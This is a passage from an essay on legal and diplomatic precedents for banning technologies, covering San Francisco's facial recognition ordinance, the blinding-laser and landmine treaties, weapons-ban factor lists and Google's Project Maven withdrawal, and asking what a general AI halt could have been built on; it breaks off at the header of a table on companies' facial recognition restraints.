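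Privacy statutes were more specific. Since 2008 Illinois has required private companies to get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprints or a scan of the face, and people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The law does not bind the police, but it affected them when the ACLU used it to sue Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from billions of photographs from the internet. In a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to the police in Illinois.

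European data protection law forbids organisations to process biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and allows the police to do it only when strictly necessary. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a school about 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22. The pupils had consented, but the authority did not think they were in a position to refuse. The European Commission later based most of its draft AI Act on the EU's power to regulate the single market, but for the restrictions on live facial recognition by police it also invoked the treaty article on data protection.

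Existing law does not necessarily lead to a ban. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had left officers too much discretion and had not properly checked the software for bias. The force then rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology.

### San Francisco's ordinance, clause by clause

The best-known ban, on facial recognition, is part of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019). The board, which is the city's legislature, first approved it in May 2019 and passed an amended text in June by ten votes to one. In the opening findings, the board cites the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, bar unreasonable searches and guarantee equal treatment, and states that the danger facial recognition poses to civil rights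 "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

The ban is one subsection of a long law about all kinds of surveillance equipment. Aaron Peskin, its sponsor, said that it was "not an anti-technology policy", and FindLaw cites a report that he played down the ban and presented the ordinance as a reform of data privacy. This is a fairly pure case of grafting a narrow ban onto a broader law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded much as the military lawyers had, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that the police could use the technology appropriately with good oversight.

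Under the law, city departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information that comes from it. The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying a person by the face, so a department could not escape the ban by having an officer make the final choice. The ban covers information because officials could otherwise ask someone else to run the search, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains in its advice on drafting such laws. Departments do not break the law if they receive a match by accident, provided they did not ask for it and they record it.

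The ordinance applies to the police and most other city departments. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigative work by certifying in writing that they need a technology and that complying would obstruct that work. Under California law, both are county officers, and a city may not hinder their investigations. The ban does not cover private businesses or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.

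To use other surveillance equipment, such as licence plate readers and drones, a department needs the supervisors to approve a written policy. The supervisors are supposed to approve it only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the use will not have a disparate impact on any community or protected class. Courts apply the disparate impact test mainly to employers and landlords, but the supervisors made it a condition for buying police equipment. In an emergency that threatens life, a department can use unapproved equipment for up to seven days. The ban on face recognition applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, which suggests that this exception does not extend to it.

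Anyone could ask a court to order the city to comply with the ordinance, after giving it written notice and 30 days to correct the problem. A successful plaintiff could recover legal fees, but the ordinance did not provide for damages.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors had to amend the law within months because it prohibited departments from possessing face recognition technology at all, which presumably included phones that unlock when they recognise their owner. In December the supervisors unanimously passed *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which lets departments keep devices with built-in face recognition that they cannot remove, as long as they do not use it. The amendment also limited lawsuits to people affected by a violation, and to violations that the city has failed to correct in time.

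### How the bans have fared

San Francisco's ban is still in the city's Administrative Code, but it covers less than it did. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which loosened several controls on police equipment. According to *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, a 2025 audit by the city Controller's Office, police drones may now use facial recognition when they pursue vehicles. The audit also lists facial recognition software among the technologies that the district attorney and the sheriff have exempted from the ordinance, and it finds that no single body monitors whether departments comply.

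The police may also have evaded the clause about information from others. Secure Justice, a non-profit, sued the city in 2024, alleging that officers had sent face searches to the police in neighbouring Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), from the local news site 48 Hills, reported the suit and a supervisor's proposal to stop private groups from enforcing the law in court. The case was still going on in July 2026, when 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) described the ban as ineffectual, a harsh judgement from an outlet that opposes police surveillance. The searches produced no useful matches, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department, and some led to arrests.

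Elsewhere, about 18 American cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, but none followed in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Some places relaxed or dropped their bans. Dave (2022) reported that Virginia was dropping its ban on local police use a year after approving it, and attributed the general retreat to rising crime and lobbying by developers. In New Orleans, where reported homicides had risen by 67 per cent in two years, the council voted four to two to let police use the software for 39 types of violent crime with a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

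In February 2026 the Milwaukee police department stopped using facial recognition "for now", after a public hearing where city commissioners learned that officers had kept using it while a policy was being drafted. More than 60 residents attended, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). A ban imposed by a police department is easier to lift than a law passed by a council.

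Bans on indiscriminate real-time scanning of crowds by police seem to have lasted best, and they are narrower than San Francisco's restriction. *Project Dystopia*, by the Washington privacy group EPIC, lists six states with such bans, including Maine and Utah. Virginia is one of them, although it gave up its broader ban. In New Orleans, a private camera network gave the police live matches anyway, but when this became public, the council considered a law endorsing the arrangement and declined to pass it, according to the ACLU.

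### What the law gave campaigners

Opponents of these technologies could use legal terms that officials already knew, such as "indiscriminate weapon" among diplomats and "disparate impact" among city attorneys. Existing law also provided forums for raising the issue and officials with authority over it. The CCW existed to consider new weapons, San Francisco's supervisors already approved the police budget, and the Swedish authority could fine a school under its existing powers.

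Officials also found legal accusations awkward to ignore. A government accused of breaking a rule it has accepted has to deny the charge, explain why the rule does not apply, or change what it is doing. A campaigner who says only that a technology is dangerous puts less pressure on officials, who can express concern and do nothing. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, traces this process in American policy on landmines, where critics drew successive administrations into repeated public arguments about the harm mines do. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the global ban, despite long-standing military opposition.

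But existing law does not explain when the campaigns began. Additional Protocol I was over thirty years old when Human Rights Watch began campaigning against autonomous weapons, and the Fourth Amendment dates from 1791. Existing law can also make a ban seem unnecessary. After Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona could suspend the company's tests under powers it already had.

### What could a general halt have been grafted onto?

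For a lawyer who wanted to stop AI development before 2023, the nearest existing principle was probably the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That reasoning seems to fit the case for a halt, but the declaration concerns damage to the environment. The European Commission extended the principle to health in 2000, though it required a scientific evaluation of the danger first and a response in proportion to it. No official body had carried out such an evaluation for advanced AI, and the United States, where most of the leading laboratories were, had never adopted the principle as a general rule.

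Precaution had nonetheless stopped a whole field of technology before. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, because a group of member states refused to let applications through. Nobody could sell a modified crop without approval, so these states could block new crops without passing a ban. Governments could not block AI in the same way, because developers needed no licence to train a model.

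Product safety law applied to AI. European authorities can take dangerous products off the market, and the Commission modelled most of its draft AI Act on that system. But the draft covered systems that a company sells or puts into service, and based most of its requirements on what people would use them for. The member states' position of December 2022 excluded systems built solely for scientific research. Regulators who rely on product safety law normally need a defective product before they can act, whereas a general halt is meant to prevent the dangerous system from being built.

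The treaty against biological weapons, which Bill Joy had offered as a model for giving up dangerous research, fits no better. It prohibits states from developing germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nearly all AI research has a peaceful justification, so a similar rule would allow it.

The duty to protect life was perhaps the most promising legal basis. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments must take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to life. Courts first applied this duty mainly to threats against particular people, but in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court applied it to climate change. It ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court accepted that the duty can cover a diffuse and largely future harm. But the judges relied partly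 on emission targets that governments had broadly agreed were necessary, and there was no similar agreement on AI.

By 2018, official interpreters of the right to life had addressed AI, but only its use in weapons. That year the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, advised states not to develop autonomous weapons unless they had established that using them would respect the right to life. It made no such recommendation about AI in general.

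These laws were a poor fit for a general halt, but the laws on searches and discrimination did not fit facial recognition perfectly either. Lawyers at the ACLU and elsewhere worked on those gaps for years, and an ACLU attorney helped draft San Francisco's ordinance. No established organisation is known to have put comparable effort into a legal case for halting AI before 2023, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the law and how much to a lack of effort.

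## What did the bans on blinding lasers and landmines show?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could cite existing treaties as well as legal principles. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons, which armies had barely begun to acquire, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades. These earlier bans might explain why diplomats took a new one seriously, since people who have agreed to one ban may find it easier to imagine another. But the two treaties came about in quite different ways, and neither weapon is much like an autonomous one.

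### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. A beam of the right wavelength can also permanently blind a person in a fraction of a second, because the eye focuses it onto the retina. Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers as early as 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Government experts discussed them as "future weapons" at conferences in 1974 and 1976. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that the experts had little information and that some thought such weapons were unlikely to appear soon. In those years the US military was already paying two companies to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters.

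In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments knew nothing of the technology and thought it was science fiction. A few states that wanted the weapons opposed the text, and the conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, but governments were just as indifferent.

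The ICRC, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, began reading military journals and concluded that somebody was building blinding laser weapons. It then held four meetings of experts. In June 1989, laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether armies were likely to make the weapons in quantity and whether they would blind people. A meeting in mid-1990 examined the technology and the medical effects. A third, that November, compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The fourth, in April 1991, brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, to consider the law. They disagreed about whether the principle of unnecessary suffering already prohibited blinding by laser, but most thought that states should add a protocol to the CCW.

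Many officials remained sceptical. They accepted limits on harm to civilians but doubted that any applied to what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle. Lasers were also accurate and did not kill. Peters replies that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so the alternative to being blinded was usually a wound the soldier would survive. Experts at the ICRC's meetings estimated that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas blinded soldiers never do.

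Lasers got onto the CCW's agenda because of landmines. In 1993 France, and later a group of 29 states, asked for a conference to review the convention, mainly to tighten its rules on mines. Sweden lobbied persistently for wording that would also allow other proposals, though neither the 29 states' letter nor a UN resolution of the same month mentioned lasers. In August 1994, government experts preparing the conference held a session on new protocols, at which 12 of the 13 countries that spoke supported a ban on blinding with lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed one.

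The US Army's lawyers decided in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing of laser weapons by 1995, but it had not fully fielded any. President Clinton wrote to members of Congress in February 1995 that talks on lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of mines. Peters finds this unconvincing, since the members Clinton was writing to were among the leaders of the campaign against mines.

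In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind someone permanently at up to a kilometre. Doswald-Beck thinks news of the two products helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer regard blinding lasers as a distant prospect. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. By September, Human Rights Watch had found six more programmes.

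On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations. A day earlier, the military had awarded a $16.8 million contract for the rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled on 5 October. Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a way to fight, and one of his officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The campaign probably prompted the review of American policy, but the outcome might have been different if the generals had wanted the weapon.

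### What Protocol IV prohibits

American officials also shaped the text that delegates negotiated in Vienna in September and October 1995. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Protocol IV instead prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Both phrases came from Perry's new policy. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have permitted any weapon with a second function. The ICRC therefore urged delegates to state that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, and they did.

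The protocol bars states from transferring the weapons to anyone, but not from making them. Ten countries wanted to ban production, while four objected that a ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. When armies use other lasers, states must take all feasible precautions against blinding people permanently, including training their soldiers. Britain and the United States wanted this duty to fall on states because they feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200.

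The protocol also exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. This could be a large loophole, because a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could reasonably call such an injury incidental. A US Army legal memorandum written weeks after the conference claimed that states had meant to prohibit only mass blinding. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996.

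The ban on blinding lasers still lets armies kill people with lasers. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* points out that the US Navy could lawfully burn enemy sailors to death with a ship's laser, and accuses the ICRC of treating disability as worse than death.

The ban on blinding lasers came into force on 30 July 1998. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC described them as the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed before anyone deployed it. This is only roughly true, because Britain had put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and the United States took two laser weapons to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. In that war, according to Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995), a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American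 soldier, whom the ICRC considered one of the first known victims.

Governments ignored the 1986 proposal to ban blinding lasers because the weapon sounded like science fiction, but they banned it nine years later. People who worried about advanced AI before 2023 often met the same reaction. That reaction can delay a proposal, but the laser case suggests that it need not keep one off the agenda for good. However, the delay for lasers ended partly because companies had working models to sell.

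### How the landmine ban left the CCW

The Vienna conference failed at its main task, which was to agree on stricter rules for mines. Nearly 70 non-governmental organisations followed the proceedings, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Delegates met twice more in Geneva and on 3 May 1996 adopted an amended protocol that fell far short of a ban. More than 40 states already supported a total ban, but decisions required consensus, so states that still relied on mines could block it.

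Canada then moved the negotiations elsewhere. Maslen and Herby, who attended the final talks for the ICRC, describe the process in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). In October 1996 Canada invited states that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not warned the other governments, and only about 50 had publicly supported a comprehensive ban at the time.

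Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue an agreement. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and in April, 121 met in Bonn to discuss how to check compliance. Some wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons. The ICRC thought a clear rule mattered more, and observed that armies had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no inspections.

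The organisers also made it very difficult for opponents to block or weaken the treaty. In June, 97 of the 156 states at a conference in Brussels signed a declaration in favour of a total ban. Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo in September, and the rest could only observe. If the voting states failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would decide. Any state that wanted an exception therefore had to persuade governments that had already promised a ban without exceptions.

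The United States still sought exceptions that would let it keep using mines in Korea and keep anti-personnel mines packed together with other weapons in a single system. Australia proposed exempting mines that could harm only combatants. The conference rejected all these proposals and finished before its allotted three weeks were up. Maslen and Herby give much of the credit to its South African chairman, Jakob Selebi. They also mention the publicity after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines and died the day before the conference opened.

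Under the treaty, states promise never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, even those that explode when somebody tampers with them. Austria's first draft prohibited mines as excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Some governments objected that this implied they had been breaking the law by using mines, and the next draft left that reasoning out of the prohibition.

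In December 1997, 121 governments signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa. The ICRC called it the first time that states had used humanitarian law to completely ban a weapon already in widespread use. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas stayed out, and several of Russia's neighbours began to withdraw in 2025. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes that the United States might have joined if the other governments had accepted the exceptions it wanted.

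The two treaties suggest that it is hard to get a ban that is both broad and supported by the main military powers. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the laser protocol, which still allows most military lasers. The mine treaty covers every anti-personnel mine, and three of the five have never joined it. People who wanted to ban autonomous weapons would probably have to accept either a narrow ban or one that some of the main military powers did not join.

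### Is the laser ban a model for autonomous weapons?

In November 2015 CCW delegates received *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic. It argues that delegates should ban autonomous weapons, as their predecessors had banned blinding lasers, and identifies five concerns raised about both weapons. Four came from critics, who said that the weapons offended the public conscience (which matters under the Martens Clause), threatened civilians and would spread easily, and that existing law was unclear about them. The fifth came from governments, which feared that a ban would hold back useful technology.

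Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons raised similar fears about how widely they would spread. In 1995 the ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Twenty years later thousands of AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting had estimated that only rich countries would have blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

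The comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons also holds fairly well for the state of the law. India thought existing law already prohibited deliberate blinding, while Argentina thought there was a gap, yet both supported a new protocol. A government could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons whether or not it believed they were already illegal.

The comparison is weaker for civilians, because the main legal objection to blinding lasers was what they did to soldiers. Human Rights Watch quotes several governments that hoped the 1995 conference would protect civilians, but the conference was mostly about mines, and some of those remarks probably were too.

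Human Rights Watch concedes that a blinding laser is one type of weapon that would not have changed warfare very much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. It concludes in its memorandum that these differences make a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. It asked states to hold at least three weeks of formal talks in 2016, agree that December to negotiate a treaty, and finish it within one or two years. States did create a formal group of experts, but they did not give it a mandate to negotiate.

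In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) replied that Human Rights Watch had overlooked how willing states would be to give up autonomous weapons. If these weapons would transform warfare, the case for banning them may be stronger, but governments also have more reason to want them. States gave up little when they banned blinding lasers. They knew what the lasers did, could still use other lasers for aiming, and could often achieve the same purpose with lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

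### Twelve factors

To support her reply, Crootof listed twelve factors that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. She had found eight by comparing attempts to ban nine kinds of weapon or warfare, from crossbows to cluster munitions, and combined these with the findings of Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, considers a weapon's effectiveness probably the most important factor. Incendiary weapons, for example, cause terrible burns, but they can reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches, which few other weapons can do. States have restricted their use near civilians but still allow it against soldiers.

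In the table, "yes" means that the factor favours a ban. The columns on lasers and autonomous weapons largely follow Crootof's assessment, with gaps filled from the negotiating history, and the landmine column rests mainly on that history. Neither Crootof nor Watts assessed AI in general, so the last column extends their factors to a halt to AI as it would have looked before 2023.

| Factor favouring a ban | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | AI in general |
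|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly | Disputed | No | No |
| Other means can achieve the same objective | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| It is not novel, and people understand its uses and effects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| States have already regulated it or something similar | No | Yes | No | No |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Armed forces have not yet integrated it | Yes | No | No | No |
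| It causes superfluous injury | Yes | Disputed | No | Does not apply |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | Disputed | No | Does not apply |
| It is notorious enough to stir the public and campaigners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enough states are committed to a ban | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Others can identify violations | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

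Blinding lasers get eight clear points and landmines seven. Autonomous weapons get one, for the strength of the campaign against them, and AI in general gets none. The last column has a "partly" because outsiders might notice a very large training run from the chips and electricity it needs, though they would miss ordinary research.

How autonomous weapons score depends heavily on how they are defined. Crootof includes weapons already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, which selects and attacks targets by itself after launch. Human Rights Watch counts only machines that operate without meaningful human control, which it says do not exist yet. On that definition, armed forces have not integrated the weapons, and nobody can be sure how effective they are. Crootof accepts that a narrow enough definition would make a treaty easier to agree on, but thinks it might also exclude nearly everything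 campaigners want to stop. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, similarly calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright".

Some factors also conflict. Banning a weapon before it is in use is easier because no army depends on it yet, but such a weapon is usually novel, which counts against a ban on Crootof's list. Watts finds that novelty has sometimes helped and sometimes hindered limits on weapons. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons.

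The list has more factors than Crootof's historical comparison has kinds of weapon, so it is unsurprising that the factors fit the cases they came from. Crootof says that her original list is not exhaustive and does not weigh the factors. State commitment is also close to the result the list is meant to predict. In 1986 blinding lasers would have lacked both public notoriety and committed states, and they gained them only because Sweden, the ICRC and others worked on the problem for nine years. A low score at the start may therefore indicate how much work remains.

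Even so, Crootof's prediction about autonomous weapons was correct. Crootof expected states to resist a specific treaty because the weapons were already uniquely effective. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also expected resistance but for nearly the opposite reason, chiefly that it was uncertain how effective the weapons would be. A decade later, there was still no treaty.

### Why was a ban with one point debated at all?

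Autonomous weapons reached the UN faster than lasers did, although they should have had a much harder time if these factors decided which bans governments would discuss. Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban in late 2012, and by May 2014 representatives of more than 80 states were meeting to discuss the weapons. A Dutch delegate remarked that no disarmament issue had ever attracted interest so quickly. Yet only five states at that meeting called for a ban, by the higher of the two counts Crootof cites.

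| | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to CCW discussion | 21 years after Sweden's first proposal, or 8 after the 1986 resolution | About 18 months after the 2012 report |
| From first CCW discussion to treaty | 14 months | None after more than 12 years |

Timing explains part of the difference. For several years after the 1986 resolution, nobody knew when states would next review the CCW, whereas by 2013 its members were meeting regularly. The ban on lasers had also shown that they could deal with a weapon in advance. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they show that the conditions for getting a ban adopted can be very different from those for getting it discussed.

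Crootof defined a successful ban as one that states both enact and largely obey, and her factors mostly concern what a government would lose by agreeing to a ban, not by discussing one. The only factor in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons was an active campaign, which is also the factor most directly useful for getting a subject onto an agenda. She regarded campaigning as far from decisive for adoption, and gave the example of nuclear weapons, which people had campaigned against for decades without securing a ban. In 2017, two years after she wrote, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has them has joined it. As with mines, willing states could produce a treaty but could not make the main military powers accept it.

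This makes the last column less informative than it looks. A halt to AI in general had almost nothing in its favour before 2023, which is a good reason to think governments would have refused one, but it doesn't explain why they never had to. Autonomous weapons scored nearly as badly, yet officials from dozens of countries spent years discussing them. The one clear difference between the two columns is that only autonomous weapons had a campaign for a ban.

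### What a poor analogy can still provide

An earlier treaty can help a campaign a good deal even if the weapons have little in common. The laser protocol gave diplomats a procedure they could repeat, from expert meetings to a new protocol under the CCW. Crootof rejected the analogy but still supported Human Rights Watch's request for a formal group of experts. She also suggested that, if the CCW made too little progress, interested states could negotiate their own treaty, as they had done for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

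Earlier campaigns also gave people experience they could use in later ones. Human Rights Watch had worked on both mines and lasers before it took up autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada, a group formed to fight landmines, produced a paper on lessons from the laser ban. Concurrent campaigns could also help each other. In 1995 the European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union endorsed a ban on blinding lasers in resolutions that were mainly about mines, which were much better known.

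The laser ban was also a useful answer to people who said states could not ban a weapon before it existed. According to Crootof, no member has violated the protocol, and no state has used permanently blinding lasers in war. Other attempts to ban weapons early have gone worse. In 1899 states prohibited projectiles that spread poisonous gas, but armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The same states also banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, and the ban did nothing to prevent the bombing of cities from aeroplanes. The laser protocol shows that an early ban can work, but perhaps only when armies do not much want the weapon.

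These bans were little help to anyone who wanted to halt AI as a whole. Lasers have many uses, from supermarket scanners to eye surgery, and governments agreed to ban one laser weapon partly because everything else would remain legal. Sweden, which had pressed for the ban longer than anyone, assured other states in 1994 that it had no wish to limit the development of laser technology, civilian or military. Human Rights Watch gave a similar assurance about autonomous weapons, saying that a ban would not affect self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones. Supporters of a general halt to AI could not offer governments such an assurance.

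## What did restraint cost those asked to accept it?

Sweden could promise in 1994 that a ban on blinding lasers would leave other lasers alone, so armies that accepted the ban lost very little. Governments may have been willing to consider bans on particular uses of AI because they, too, would lose little. We can check this explanation because several governments and companies accepted a restraint when it meant giving up almost nothing, and later found that it meant giving up a good deal. If they had accepted it because they had little to lose, many of them should then have abandoned it.

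### Military value against horribleness

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) offers a model of how states make this calculation. Scharre directs research at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Lamberth also worked. They compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present and concluded that a limit works best when states want it (desirability) and can keep to it (feasibility).

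The desirability of restraint depends on a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness". A weapon has high value if it wins battles or does something no other weapon can. It seems horrible if it causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians, makes a crisis more dangerous or threatens the social order. Military value matters most because security is states' first priority. Nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful. Chemical weapons are also useful, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, but most governments have decided that this advantage does not justify the suffering or the risk that the enemy will use gas in return.

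Feasibility has four parts. First, the rule must be clear. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule that allows gas in some circumstances. Second, states must be able to comply during a war. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships before the crews were safe, but a submarine that surfaced to help a crew was easy to attack, and the rule collapsed in the Second World War. Third, states need some way to check on each other, though not necessarily inspectors. The naval treaty of 1922 had none, perhaps because it is hard to hide a battleship while building it. Fourth, it helps if few governments have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union kept some very complicated treaties partly because there were only two parties.

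Blinding lasers had limited military value, because armies could often use temporary dazzlers instead. People found permanent blinding horrible, partly because it was a new kind of injury. The ban was also clear, and because it depended on what a laser was designed to do, engineers could not make it obsolete by changing the laser's power or wavelength. To comply, an army only had to avoid buying one kind of weapon.

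The ban does worse on the other two parts of feasibility, because it has no inspection system and many countries could have built the weapon. It has held anyway, which suggests that governments need less reassurance about their rivals when they give up little themselves.

The model is hard to test because nobody can measure horribleness, and once a ban has succeeded, it is easy to conclude that the weapon was never very useful. Like Crootof's factors, the model is also about whether bans work, not how they get onto an agenda.

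The limits that governments can most easily accept may be among the hardest to maintain. A government gives up less by limiting how it uses a weapon than by giving up the weapon entirely, but Scharre and Lamberth find that partial limits have a much worse record in war. The CCW's rules for keeping mines and incendiary weapons away from civilians were, in their words, "a miserable failure", whereas complete bans have mostly held.

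### What the 2015 letter asked of researchers

The people who built AI had even less to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons than armies had from the ban on blinding lasers. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By January 2016, Stop Killer Robots had counted 3,037 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 from others.

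Much of the letter is about an arms race, but one passage is about the researchers' own interests. The signatories wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so. They feared a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and to the physicists who had supported the ban on blinding lasers.

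The signatories presented a ban as a way to protect AI. A researcher working on translation or medical scans would lose nothing if governments banned killer robots, and might keep the public's goodwill. Even researchers with military funding could sign, because the letter excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from the ban, the word "offensive" left room for defensive systems, and the signatories said AI could make battlefields safer in many ways.

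The comparison with chemists is a good one. In 1997 American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty banning chemical weapons. They did not make such weapons, and they estimated that staying out of the treaty could cost them $600 million a year in exports, because its members would restrict trade with countries that had not joined.

It is not clear how many people signed because they feared a backlash. Researchers also gave up nothing by signing, because the letter asked only governments to act. Some companies made commitments of their own. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm with military customers, promised in 2014 not to build killer robots. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, joined many others in pledging not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. But most of those who signed had no plans to develop such weapons.

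A general halt, by contrast, would have stopped the very work that the 2015 letter was meant to protect.

### How much did the companies give up?

Google had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. After thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned, the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published a set of AI principles in June 2018, promising not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

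The Maven contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million. Internal emails obtained by *The Intercept* suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the parent company's 2018 revenue. In October 2018, Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it is doubtful that the pledge cost Google the contract.

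Three other companies announced restraints on facial recognition within four days of each other in June 2020, during the George Floyd protests.

| Company | What it announced | What is known of the revenue at stake | What it did later |
|---|---|---|---|
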